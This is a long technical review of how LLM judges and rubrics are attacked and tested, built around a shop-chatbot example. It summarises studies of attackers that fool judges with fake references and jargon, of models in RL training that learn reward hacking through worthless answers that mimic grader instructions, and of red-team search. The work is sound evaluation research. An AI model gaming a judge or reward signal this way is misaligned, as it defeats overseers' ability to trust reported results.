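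Roy and colleagues report that the limited version lowered the fool rate by roughly eight times as much as it lowered agreement. But a point on one measure isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so the ratio can't show whether the trade was a good one. The refined sets also contain 18 criteria instead of 20, so the averages don't cover quite the same items. The limited version did lower the fool rate in all four datasets, by 6.5 to 15.9 points.

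### Why a precise criterion can be easier to exploit

Perhaps surprisingly, AgentEval's broad criteria had a lower fool rate than PReMISE's more specific ones. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the precise target that a specific criterion gives the attacker. For example, one of their criteria requires a response to base all its claims on reported evidence or established mechanisms. The attacker can then use references and technical vocabulary to make unsupported claims look well founded. A criterion that requires only helpfulness gives the attacker no such guidance.

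Suppose the shop is choosing between "The answer is helpful" and "The answer cites the section of the returns policy that it relies on." An answer that misleads the customer isn't helpful, so it can meet the broad criterion only if the judge makes an error. The precise criterion replaces what the shop wants with something a judge can see. An attacker can meet it without any judge error by citing the right section and misstating what it says, even though the answer misleads the customer.

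The results fit this explanation only loosely. CritiQ's criteria are broad qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, yet their fool rate was close to that of PReMISE. Some of AgentEval's advantage may also come from the verifier, which could be less likely to flag an answer as violating the intent of a vague criterion. Refinement lowered the fool rate by making the criteria more explicit, for example with clauses that name features the judge should not reward. A better test would vary the precision of a single criterion and keep its subject fixed.

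### How far the verifier's mistakes could inflate the rate

To check the verifier, Roy and colleagues had three people label 42 answers that the judge had scored at 7 or more. The attacker had written 25 of them, and the other 17 were ordinary model answers. By majority vote, the people decided that 19 of the 42 answers were exploits. The verifier labelled 22 answers as exploits, and the human majority agreed on 16 of those, for a precision of 72.7 percent. It caught 16 of the 19 human-labelled exploits, for a recall of 84.2 percent.

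If this precision holds for the whole audit, people would confirm 33.7 of the 46.4 points (0.727 × 46.4), and the other 12.7 would be false alarms. The same correction lowers the refined rate from 36.0 percent to 26.2 percent and the improvement from 10.4 points to about 7.5. The verifier also misses some exploits. Dividing 33.7 by the recall to account for them gives an estimate of 40.1 percent.

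The correction assumes that the verifier is as precise on the audit's attacks as it was on the 42 answers. It may be more precise on attacks, because precision depends on the mix of answers. All 19 of the human-labelled exploits came from the attacker's 25 answers, and people judged all 17 ordinary answers genuine. At worst, all six of the verifier's false alarms in this sample were attacker-written answers, and its precision on attacks was 72.7 percent. If all six were ordinary answers, its precision on attacks was 100 percent, and the 46.4 points need no reduction. But the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the worst-case figure, 16 out of 22, runs from about 52 to 87 percent, which would put the confirmed part of the 46.4 points anywhere from 24 to 40.

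The correction also assumes the same precision for every rubric source, before and after refinement. This is harder to defend because the verifier also reads the criterion. Rewriting the criterion could make the verifier more lenient, which would lower the fool rate even if the judge still passed the same bad answers.

Roy and colleagues describe the verifier as blind to the judge's score. Its prompt omits the exact score and the attacker's strategy, but it includes the fact that a judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10, which is a passing score. An evaluator could avoid this by mixing low-scoring answers into the batch and leaving the score out of the prompt.

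The prompt also has the verifier judge whether an answer is gaming the criterion, which is narrower than judging whether the answer is bad. Under its instructions, the verifier should label a sincere attempt genuine even if it contains errors. If the shop's chatbot had promised 60 days by mistake, the verifier could therefore label the reply genuine, and the Verified Fool Rate would exclude a clear false accept. An evaluator who wants to count false accepts should use the reference check to test whether the answer violates the intent, regardless of how the answer came about.

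### Why the rate cannot identify the cause

The Verified Fool Rate does not measure whether an answer meets the written text (S), so the same rate can have different causes. Suppose that 232 of 500 attacks on "The answer states the return period for electronics" succeed, a rate of 46.4 percent. If all 232 replies give the correct period but give false information about the receipt, they are specification gaps, and the shop should rewrite the criterion. If all 232 state no return period, they are judge errors, and the shop should look at its judge.

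Roy and colleagues' evidence criterion explicitly rules out assertions that lack direct support, although they present it as an example of how precise wording exposes a rubric to attack. An answer with invented sources violates the criterion, so S = no, and a judge that passes the answer does not reveal a gap in the text. The judge has either overlooked a visible problem (a judge error) or had no means of checking the sources (missing evidence).

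A successful rewrite does not prove that the old text was at fault, because a better specification can compensate for a weak judge. For example, adding that invented sources earn no credit may only remind a careless judge of something the criterion already required. The attacker and the verifier also read the new text, so a lower fool rate can mean that the judge rejects more bad answers, that the attacker writes fewer of them, or that the verifier flags fewer.

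Yang and colleagues try to revise the rubric after every confirmed attack, so they treat the rubric as at fault even if the judge misread a clear criterion.

The missing step is to determine S for the confirmed false accepts, as the shop's two employees did. This takes time, since a 46.4 percent rate on 20 criteria produces 4,640 cases, but a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate roughly how many are gaps, judge errors and undecided cases.

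### Whether training will find the same weaknesses

A deliberate attacker can show that a weakness exists, but a model in training will exploit it only if its answers trigger the weakness and the judge rewards them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an audit before training can predict which weakness a model will exploit first.

In one study, researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. Its only reward came from an LLM judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, including bare punctuation, unsupported claims that the answer is correct and text that imitates an instruction to the grader. None of these matches the correct answer, so a judge that accepts one has made an error. The study is therefore about weak judges, and it doesn't show whether models find gaps in a specification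 in the same way.

Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it. Each training step used 256 answers, so

exposure = 256 × production rate × acceptance rate

This is the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect per step at the start of training. In one run, the two leading candidates were as follows:

| Kind of worthless answer | Production rate | Acceptance rate | Exposure |
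|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority without working | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claim of a proof without the proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

An audit of the judge alone would have ranked the claimed proof as the greater danger. Starting at step 60, the model instead exploited the appeal to authority, and the claimed proof disappeared from its answers.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the study's 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind of answer with the highest exposure spread first. The acceptance rate alone identified that kind of answer in 6 runs, and the production rate alone in 2. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. For six of these, including the one in the table, they chose two kinds of answer for which exposure and one of its factors predicted different winners, and the prediction from exposure was correct every time. In the other four, they blocked one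 kind of answer by rule. The prediction from exposure was correct in three of those runs, and the prediction from the acceptance rate was correct in none.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9 percent of the model's own answers correctly, averaged over right and wrong ones, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another classified 93.3 percent correctly, and the model exploited it in only one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept some of the worthless answers.

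Hard problems also made exploitation more likely, and it never occurred on the easy ones. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of eight answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which determines how strongly training reinforces it. The advantage is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20 percent of answers, as it might on hard problems, and 0.70 when it accepts 64 percent. A worthless answer that fools the judge on a hard problem is often one of the few in its group to get a reward, so training reinforces it more.

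The predictions apply only to the first weakness the model exploits. In six runs, another kind of worthless answer spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. So a weakness that ranks low on exposure can still matter in a long training run if the model keeps producing answers that exploit it.

On its own, the model almost never produced the worthless answers. Lyu and colleagues found 19 among 174,760 responses, so they mixed such answers into an earlier round of training, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most main runs and 3 to 3.8 percent in the six two-candidate runs. In three control runs without this step, no exploitation occurred, even with the most vulnerable judge. The model was also small and trained for only 300 steps, and a larger model might discover kinds of answer that nobody was tracking. The study provides good evidence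 that both factors matter, but little evidence of how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

The shop can use the same reasoning. Its attacker may fool the judge in half of its attempts with a kind of answer that the chatbot never gives. The shop can check by looking for such answers in a sample of the chatbot's ordinary output. If it finds none in 4,000 independent answers, the true rate is probably below 0.075 percent. This is reassuring for a small shop, but at that rate there could still be up to 75 such answers in 100,000 conversations.

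### How a search can mislead

A weak attacker may miss even a severe weakness. In one check, Lyu and colleagues trained the unmodified model against a judge that accepted some worthless answers more than 60 percent of the time. The model produced only 5 worthless answers in 76,800 responses and no exploitation followed, so the final result alone would have made the judge look safe. Qin and colleagues similarly treat their exploit rate as specific to the attacker they used, not as an upper limit.

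The evaluator can test the search by planting a weakness. The shop might temporarily delete the criterion about receipts and see whether the attacker finds answers that exploit the gap. If it doesn't, its failure to break the original specification is very little evidence that the specification is sound. Lyu and colleagues ran a comparable check with a judge built to accept every answer in the wrong format, and the model began to exploit it at step 150.

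Roy and colleagues call their fool rate a lower bound on exploitability, since a stronger attacker may find more exploits. They are right about the attacker, but the verifier's false alarms inflate the reported rate, so the true rate for this attacker could be lower. The rate for a stronger attacker could still be higher than both.

Near-duplicates can make one weakness look like many. If the shop's attacker finds that the judge ignores false statements about receipts, it can repeat the trick for headphones, cameras and kettles and report 200 successes that all exploit the same weakness. The shop should report both the number of successful attempts and the number of distinct weaknesses. It can group cases together if one change to the criterion, or correcting one misreading, would stop them all. Different wording doesn't show that weaknesses are distinct, since replies in five languages may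 rely on the same omission.

An evaluator who tests only one string from each group may miss others in the group that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for a single string could differ from its group's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for unsafe behaviour by models and agents. The system directs more attempts at the categories of risk that have already produced failures, but continues to sample the others. It varies the setting, role, language, format and form of interaction to avoid repeating one test in different words. For every model with a replay baseline, this adaptive search found failures at a higher rate than simply replaying the existing test cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that this rate does not estimate how often failures occur in use, because the search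 concentrates on weak spots. Changing the pair of models that wrote and judged the tests also changed which failures were found, so a search with one pair finds only some of them.

A search for false accepts also needs ordinary answers as a baseline. Suppose the shop checks 500 replies from its chatbot and 500 from each of two attackers, and labels both the low-scoring and high-scoring replies.

| Source | Replies | Bad replies | False accepts | Share of bad replies accepted |
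|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 500 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Attacker A | 500 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Attacker B | 500 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

Attacker A produces twenty times as many false accepts as the chatbot, but only because it writes twenty times as many bad replies. The judge is no more likely to accept its bad replies than the chatbot's accidental ones. Attacker B, however, has found something that makes bad replies more likely to pass. Labeling only the high-scoring replies can't show whether an attacker wrote more bad replies or made them more likely to pass, because the number of bad replies the judge rejected remains unknown.

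The baseline also exposes errors in the reference check. Roy and colleagues' verifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 23 answers that people considered genuine, or 26 percent. Suppose a judge gives 80 percent of a chatbot's good answers at least 7 out of 10, and the verifier wrongly flags 26 percent of those. The verifier would then flag 21 percent of all the good answers (0.8 × 0.26) as exploits, although no attacker wrote them.

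## Testing the judge while the specification stays fixed

Once the shop has confirmed some false accepts, it can test whether its judge is at fault by keeping the specification fixed and changing either the answers or the judge. There are four ways to do this.

| Control | Procedure | What a bad result implies | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known verdicts | Score answers whose correct verdicts people have already worked out from the text | The judge misapplies text that people find clear | Whether the judge can handle answers written to fool it |
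| Planted defect | Add one fault to a good answer and score both versions | The judge overlooks the fault or gives it no weight | Whether the judge would detect other faults |
| Equivalent answers | Score answers that differ only in ways the criteria ignore | At least one of the unequal scores is unreliable | Whether a shared verdict is correct |
| Judge swap | Score the same answers with a second judge | At least one judge is wrong, or the text is undecided | Whether both judges make the same mistake |

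### Criteria with known verdicts

Suppose the shop collects 60 replies that plainly omit the return period and 60 that plainly state it, and two employees confirm each label before the judge sees the replies. The specification settles these cases, so any verdict that differs from the label is a judge error, even if the specification has gaps elsewhere. If the judge rejects all 60 replies that omit the period, it probably accepts fewer than 5 percent of such replies in general.

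Two benchmarks use this design on a larger scale. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) took criteria that people had written or checked for instruction-following tests and paired them with ordinary model answers. Models then set the labels. Four judge models marked each answer against its whole checklist, and Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged each remaining criterion separately. The cases on which they now agreed became an Easy set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four explanations and gave their own verdicts. The cases on which these two agreed became a Hard set of 1,452, and Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

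The scores below are averages of the accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores about 50.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

The Hard cases were chosen because four capable models disagreed on them, so GPT-4o's 44 percent error rate on them does not apply to ordinary use. The highest-scoring judge, o3, helped set the labels. The labels also contain errors, since people agreed with only 85 percent of them in a random sample of 160 from both sets. A judge that read every criterion exactly as people do might score only about 85. GPT-4o is well below that level, but the benchmark can't show whether o3 has room to improve.

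In the agentic benchmark of Peng and colleagues, two groups of people independently labelled all 2,458 pairs, agreed on 90.4 percent and then settled the rest. Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6 percent of the source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so few undecided cases should remain. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and the best judge of coding agents, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. Against the same final labels, human annotators averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding agents. On clear criteria, the best judges therefore made about as many errors as trained people. The weakest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 51.6 on research reports, which is little better than guessing.

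Judges with similar scores can make opposite errors. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional or inapplicable conditions as obligatory. With a criterion for the shop such as "If the customer asks about electronics, the answer mentions the receipt", such a judge might fail a reply about shoes for not mentioning a receipt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. In research reports, however, GPT-5.4 was among the permissive judges and Opus 4.7 was the strict one.

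An evaluator should report the two error rates separately. Suppose judge A wrongly accepts 16 percent of bad replies and wrongly rejects 2 percent of good ones, while judge B wrongly accepts 2 percent and wrongly rejects 16 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, both judges are 91 percent accurate, but A accepts eight times as many of the bad replies as B.

The way the prompt groups criteria also matters. With reasoning enabled, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2 when Pan and colleagues asked about each criterion separately and 70.4 when it marked the whole checklist at once. Dev and colleagues found that a single prompt worked better, but they measured the error in overall scores, which may explain part of the difference, and the length of the material may explain more. Peng and colleagues found that combining criteria made little difference on reports of about 7,000 tokens,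 but every judge they tested did worse with four or five criteria at once on coding records of about 49,000 tokens. The shop should test its judge with the prompt and grouping of criteria it will use in practice.

A judge can pass this test and still be easy to fool, as Lyu and colleagues found with a judge that was highly accurate on a model's ordinary answers.

### Answers with one planted defect

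In a planted-defect test, the evaluator takes a good answer, adds one fault and has the judge score both versions. Any other weaknesses appear in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in score.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 472 such pairs from the work of research agents, which search for information and write reports on it. For each pair, a language model rewrote one step or passage to introduce a chosen fault, such as omitted evidence. Two annotators checked that the fault appeared only in the new version and that the edit had added no other major fault. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

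The best judges succeeded on 45.7 percent of the pairs with faulty reasoning, 54.5 percent of those with faulty use of tools and 47.5 percent of those with faulty reports. Ties count as failures, so these figures can't be compared with the 50 percent expected from coin-flipping. A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would score zero. Qwen3-32B scored zero on the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave tied scores. A tie can mean that the judge missed the fault, or that it detected the fault but didn't deduct a whole point for it. An evaluator can read the judge's explanations to find out which happened.

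Much of the difficulty lay in finding the fault. When judges assessed individual steps instead of the agent's whole record, GPT-5.4's success rate on the reasoning pairs rose from 37.1 to 55.7 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. Judging the whole record worked better for some faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic. Judges had more trouble picking the original from a set with four to seven damaged versions than scoring a single pair, especially when they judged whole records. This is a problem for systems that generate many candidates and keep the best.

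A planted defect tests the judge alone only if the specification clearly penalizes it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed reports passage by passage, it detected 23.2 percent of the planted defects with a general instruction to rate quality and 56.9 percent with separate scoring dimensions. The judge and the defects were the same in both cases, so the general instruction caused some of the misses.

The shop can use this by planting two kinds of defect. Suppose the criterion requires only the return period, and the good reply is "You have 30 days, and please bring your receipt." If the shop deletes the return period, the reply no longer meets the criterion, so the score should fall. If it instead changes the ending to "and you don't need a receipt", the specification doesn't cover the defect, so a literal judge's score should stay the same and a purposive judge's should fall.

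### Equivalent answers that should score alike

An evaluator can also test a judge without knowing the correct verdicts. Answers that are the same in every respect the criteria cover should all get the same score.

The clearest example is the Django task django-10914, which asked for a new default value for the permissions of uploaded files. Gerek and colleagues' judge gave three of four equivalent patches 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Twelve of the fourteen submitted patches made the same effective change as the project's own solution, including these four, which changed nothing else.

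One line of the settings decides the criteria on the default permissions, whether a website's own choice still overrides the default, and whether a website can opt out. That line had the same effect in all four patches, so verdicts on the same criterion that differ between patches cannot all be right. Gerek and colleagues count this as a rating error. The scores don't show whether 0.76 or 0.24 is closer to the truth. If a criterion were undecided, neither verdict would contradict the text, but a judge that changes its interpretation between patches would still be unreliable.

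The difference is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise. Gerek and colleagues had the judge score 400 patches five times each under fixed rubrics, and the standard deviation of a patch's score averaged 0.020. The gap of 0.52 is 26 times as large. But some patches' scores vary more than average, and the judge had scored each of these four only once. Scoring all four several more times would show whether the low score was an accident or the judge was reacting to an irrelevant difference between the patches. The remedy depends on which it was. Taking a majority of several verdicts reduces accidental errors, and Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes bring most of the benefit, but voting doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

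The shop could check whether the judge gives the same verdict to "You have 30 days to return your headphones" and "Headphones can come back within 30 days." It must first confirm that the two replies are equivalent on every criterion, since rewording may affect politeness or length even when the return period stays the same. Consistent verdicts don't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge that accepts every reply is also consistent.

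### Scoring the same answers with another judge

Swapping the judge shows how much a result depends on the judge. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers from a small Qwen model against the same checklists. When the judges marked each whole checklist without reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the answers 55 percent and GPT-4o gave them 80 percent. When they reasoned about each criterion separately, the three judges' scores ranged from 62 to 74 percent. The swap alone doesn't show which judge was right, but GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on the Hard set, which gives some reason to trust it more.

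Changing a judge's settings can have a similar effect to changing its model. When Gerek and colleagues raised their judge's reasoning effort from none to medium, the average score changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. They could not tell which setting was more accurate. An evaluator should therefore record the model, its settings and its prompt, and treat the judge as new if any of them changes.

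### A search that one judge rewarded and another resisted

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a search fooled one judge but not a cheaper, less capable one. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to a short Python task in twelve rounds of eight, and the two best solutions from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of a solution's score came from tests that the search could see, and half from an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, running a standard configuration from the evaluation package DeepEval.

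A separate set of held-out tests checked whether the programs were correct, and the search never received these results. Gozel counted a candidate as wrongly accepted if it scored at least 0.8 and failed the held-out tests. A program that passed all the visible tests already had 0.5, so it needed only 0.6 out of 1 from the judge to reach 0.8.

On two of the four tasks, the generator wrote correct programs from the start, which left nothing to exploit. On the third, parsing durations, the evaluator wrongly accepted 37 of 96 candidates in one run and 41 in another, although both runs ended with correct programs. The fourth task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). The evaluator wrongly accepted 90 of 96 candidates in the first run of this task and 93 in the second.

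The winning program also merged (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. All the candidates passed the visible tests, because none of those tests had an input on which this program and a correct one would give different results. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. The task was about closed intervals, which touch only if they share an endpoint. On that reading, S = no and the verdict is a judge error. An example in the task would still have helped, because a reader who thinks of intervals as runs of whole numbers might see 2 and 3 as neighbours.

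With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the evaluator wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 candidates on the same task, and the search ended with a correct program. This suggests that the task description was clear enough and that Opus had misread it. However, Gozel ran a new search for Haiku, so the two judges did not score the same programs. If Haiku marked down the faulty program early, the search would have stopped producing it, and the 4 out of 96 would be weak evidence of how often Haiku accepts that fault when it appears. A true judge swap would have Haiku score the 183 programs that the evaluator wrongly accepted with Opus.

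Gozel also asked each judge to solve each task itself, three times, and scored the solutions on the held-out tests. Opus solved the interval task once, and its solutions contained variants of the same mistake about touching intervals. Haiku solved it all three times. Neither model solved the duration task. This probe took twelve calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku.

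The probe is useful because it tests a judge's reading of the task before the judge sees any candidate. If a model makes the same error in its own solution, it probably did not accept the candidate's error through carelessness alone. But each model made only three attempts. Even if the two were equally good at the interval task, four successes in six attempts would split three to one in Haiku's favour a fifth of the time. The errors in Opus's own solutions match the error it praised, which is stronger evidence than the success rates.

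### Making the judge answer first

If a judge can solve a task but still accepts wrong answers, the way it judges may be at fault. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen3-4B, was given a problem and a proposed answer but no answer key. The proposed answers came from a model trained on the judge's approval. When Zhou told the judge to work out the solution itself and to reject the answer if in doubt, it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the proposed answer still in view, it accepted 1.2 percent. Zhou concludes that the judge had anchored on the proposed answer while working out its own.

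A judge that commits to an answer independently, and accepts only an exact match, can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. Therefore

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − a

where the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and a is the judge's own accuracy on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems when it could not see a proposed answer, so the limit was 7 percent. A rate of 71.9 percent means that the judge was not working independently, whatever its prompt told it to do. For diagnosis this is as good as a judge swap, and it needs only one model. The problems were clear enough for the judge to solve, so its false accepts came from the way it judged.

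The formula also predicts when the method will fail. A judge that can't do the task has a low *a*, so the method gives it little protection. In Zhou's experiments with programming problems, a system picked the judge's favourite of 16 programs. With the weak Qwen3-1.7B as judge, the share of chosen programs that the judge passed exceeded the share that worked by 58.8 percentage points, and committing first widened the gap to 63.7 points. With the larger Qwen3-8B, committing first narrowed the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7.

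Gozel found both outcomes with the same judge, Opus. When Opus had to solve the interval task before scoring, the number of wrongly accepted candidates fell from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. Gozel recorded the judge's solution in one of these runs, and it was correct. On the duration task, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's recorded solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. The judge compared every candidate with this solution, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. One run largely recovered, but in the other, the final programs scored 0.667 on the held-out tests, the same as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator gave them 0.99.

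The success on the interval task may have involved some luck. The judge uses one solution per run for all 96 candidates, so a single mistake affects every comparison. If Opus solves the task only one time in three, it would get it right in both runs only one time in nine. Its true success rate may well be higher, since three attempts are too few to estimate it accurately, but the probe was a better predictor of the failure on durations than of the success on intervals.

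In the shop example, a judge that commits first would read the returns policy and write "30 days" before checking the chatbot's reply. It would then probably notice that a reply of "60 days" is wrong. But if it misread the policy and wrote "60 days", it would accept every reply with the same error and reject the correct ones. The method also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, so it suits a return period better than an apology to an angry customer.

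Few evaluators have this protection by default. Gozel examined the standard judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 where committing first would make sense. None required it, and nine included an instruction to reason step by step with the candidate already visible, much like the one that failed in Zhou's test.

### How reliable the coding study is

All of Gozel's counts depend on the held-out tests, which could have gaps or be too strict. To look for gaps, Gozel wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs. The tests caught fifteen but missed one that reordered the list it received, because the only check for this used a list that was already in order.

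To look for excessive demands, Gozel tried to trace each check to a sentence in the task description. Two checks had no such basis: one required the interval program to leave its input unchanged, and the other required the duration program to raise a particular kind of error when it received something other than text. Gozel discovered only after the experiments were over that both had been in use, and then retested all 1,642 stored candidates on each check separately. Removing the two checks did not change the number of wrongly accepted candidates in any run. It lowered the average correctness of the interval programs from 0.68 to 0.52 in the first run and from 0.67 to 0.51 in the second, because every interval program had passed the unjustified check and gained credit for it.

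The tests were also coarse. The four tasks had thirteen checks in total, and durations had only three, so a duration program could score only 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. With so few possible scores, it is less striking that the final programs and the judge's solution both scored 0.667. Gozel's preset rule for admitting tasks to the study excluded all four, three of them because their held-out tests were too coarse. Gozel reported all four tasks anyway and called the rule a design error.

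The study used one generator and judges from one developer, and each Haiku result comes from a single run. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, as disclosed in the paper, and so has a commercial interest in showing that standard judges fail. Others can check the counts using the published tests and run records, but Gozel did not publish the search code or the prompts. The study is good evidence that a judge can praise a fault it has correctly described, and that a more capable model can be the worse judge of a particular task, but it can't show how common either problem is.

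### What a second judge can settle

If one judge reads the specification correctly and another doesn't, the specification was sufficient for at least one judge, and the judge that got it wrong is the more likely problem. But a judge can reject a bad answer without having read the specification correctly. It may have rejected the answer for a reason that isn't in the specification, or it may reject nearly everything.

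Suppose the shop has a second judge score its hundred false accepts, for which two employees have already determined S.

| Cause of the false accept | Accepted by the first judge | Rejected by the second | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge error | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Undecided case | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 55 |

If the shop counted every answer the second judge rejected as an error by the first, it would get 45 errors, although only 28 are real. In the ten specification gaps, the second judge rejected an answer that met the written specification, perhaps because it inferred what the shop wanted. The shop can find many of these by checking whether the second judge's explanation relies on a written requirement. It should also include good replies to check whether the second judge is simply stricter. The comparison also favours the second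 judge because all hundred answers were chosen from those the first judge had passed.

The 55 answers that both judges accepted are harder to interpret. Most reflect gaps in the specification, but seven are errors that the judges share, and we can't tell which are which from the verdicts alone. Zhou's study shows how common shared errors can be. After a model had trained on one judge's approval, a panel of three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55 percent of its wrong answers in one run, and 65 percent on average over three runs. These were mathematics problems with a single whole number as the answer, so the panel's mistakes can't be explained by gaps in the specification.

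Lenient judges will often accept the same wrong answers even without a common weakness, which is a simpler explanation for much of the agreement that Zhou calls a shared blind spot. In the 55 percent run, the three judges individually accepted between 57 and 92 percent of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 497 of the same wrong answers, compared with the actual 581.

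Swapping the judge may be more informative when the judges are stronger. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding tasks, so one judge often got right what another got wrong. But they had removed the ambiguous criteria, and nobody had written the answers to fool a judge. Errors may overlap more among the false accepts that an attacker finds.

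When every judge accepts a bad answer, the shop can ask the models to solve the task from the text alone. If they succeed, as Qwen3-4B did on most of Zhou's problems, the text was sufficient and the fault is in how they judge. If they fail, the cause is still unknown. Neither Opus nor Haiku solved Gozel's duration task, but the checks they had to pass included the unjustified one, so a model could fail without misreading the task. Opus's recorded solution failed a different check, for badly formed durations, which Gozel had traced to the task description. The text did cover that case, but a person had to compare the check with the text to establish this.

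## Testing the specification while the judge stays fixed

In a specification swap, the counterpart of a judge swap, the same judge rescores the same answers under a different specification. The answers have to stay the same because an attacker that reads the new specification will write new answers for it, and the evaluator then can't tell whether the new specification or the new answers changed the scores. Roy and colleagues' audit of their rewritten criteria had this problem.

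The shop can compare three texts:

- Original: "The answer states the return period for electronics."
- Repaired, by an employee who knows the intent: "The answer gives the correct return period for electronics in days, and nothing in it contradicts the returns policy."
- Deliberately crude: "The answer is friendly and clear."

Suppose the judge rescores the hundred false accepts and a hundred good replies under each text, and accepts these numbers:

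| Answers | Original, rescored | Repaired | Crude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 specification gaps | 49 | 4 | 48 |
| 35 judge errors | 29 | 17 | 33 |
| 15 undecided cases | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| All 100 false accepts | 91 | 23 | 95 |
| 100 good replies | 96 | 93 | 97 |

The shop chose the hundred false accepts because they had passed once, so it also has to rescore them under the original text. Nine of them now fail under that text, so a repair that stopped only nine would be no improvement.

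With the repaired specification, the judge rejects 68 of the remaining 91. Twelve of those 68 already violated the original specification, so the new wording only helped the judge notice them. The other 23 still pass even though the repaired specification clearly rules them out. These are judge errors or cases of missing evidence, so rewriting the specification further is unlikely to be the best remedy.

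The shop chose only bad answers that its judge had accepted under the original text, which makes that text look weak and no better than the crude one. The judge had rejected 900 other bad answers under the original text. The shop would have to rescore those under the crude text to find out how much the original helps the judge reject bad answers.

The last row shows whether the repair is too strict. Three good replies that gave the customer's last day as a date now fail, because the new text requires a number of days. A text that required the whole returns policy word for word would stop nearly every attack, and it would look like the best repair if the test left out the good replies. The employee should also write the repair from only half of the false accepts and test it on the other half, since a text can list the faults of known answers and miss similar faults in others.

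### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

ImpossibleRubrics, the benchmark that produced the ivermectin example, compares specifications on a larger scale. Each task has a question q, a closed set of documents D and a certificate c, which defines an honest answer. The question presses for a conclusion that the documents can't support. Qin and colleagues assign four roles to language models:

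1. The generator reads the question and documents and writes a rubric r with scores from 0 to 100. Its prompt does not mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. The attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer a* that should score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, applies the rubric to a* and to a fixed honest answer a₀ without knowing which is which.
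4. The oracle, also Claude Opus 5, is the reference check. It decides whether a* violates the certificate.

The attack exploits the rubric if

J(a*; r, q, D) ≥ J(a₀; r, q, D) and H(a*; c) = 0

where H is 1 if an answer satisfies the certificate and 0 if it doesn't. There is no pass mark. A rubric that gave every answer zero would produce a tie, which counts as a success for the attacker, so a rubric can't earn a low exploit rate by rejecting everything.

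A rubric could score well by always rewarding refusals. To check for this, Qin and colleagues added 48 questions that the documents do answer. Rubrics from three generators ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer in all 144 cases. However, a crude rubric that rewarded decisiveness also passed, so the check detects only gross faults.

In the ivermectin case, the rubric's problems went beyond the points it gave for answering 0.0%. It gave another 30 points for stating a single percentage without hedging, and under its notes a refusal earned none of those 30. Haiku was therefore following the rubric when it penalized honesty.

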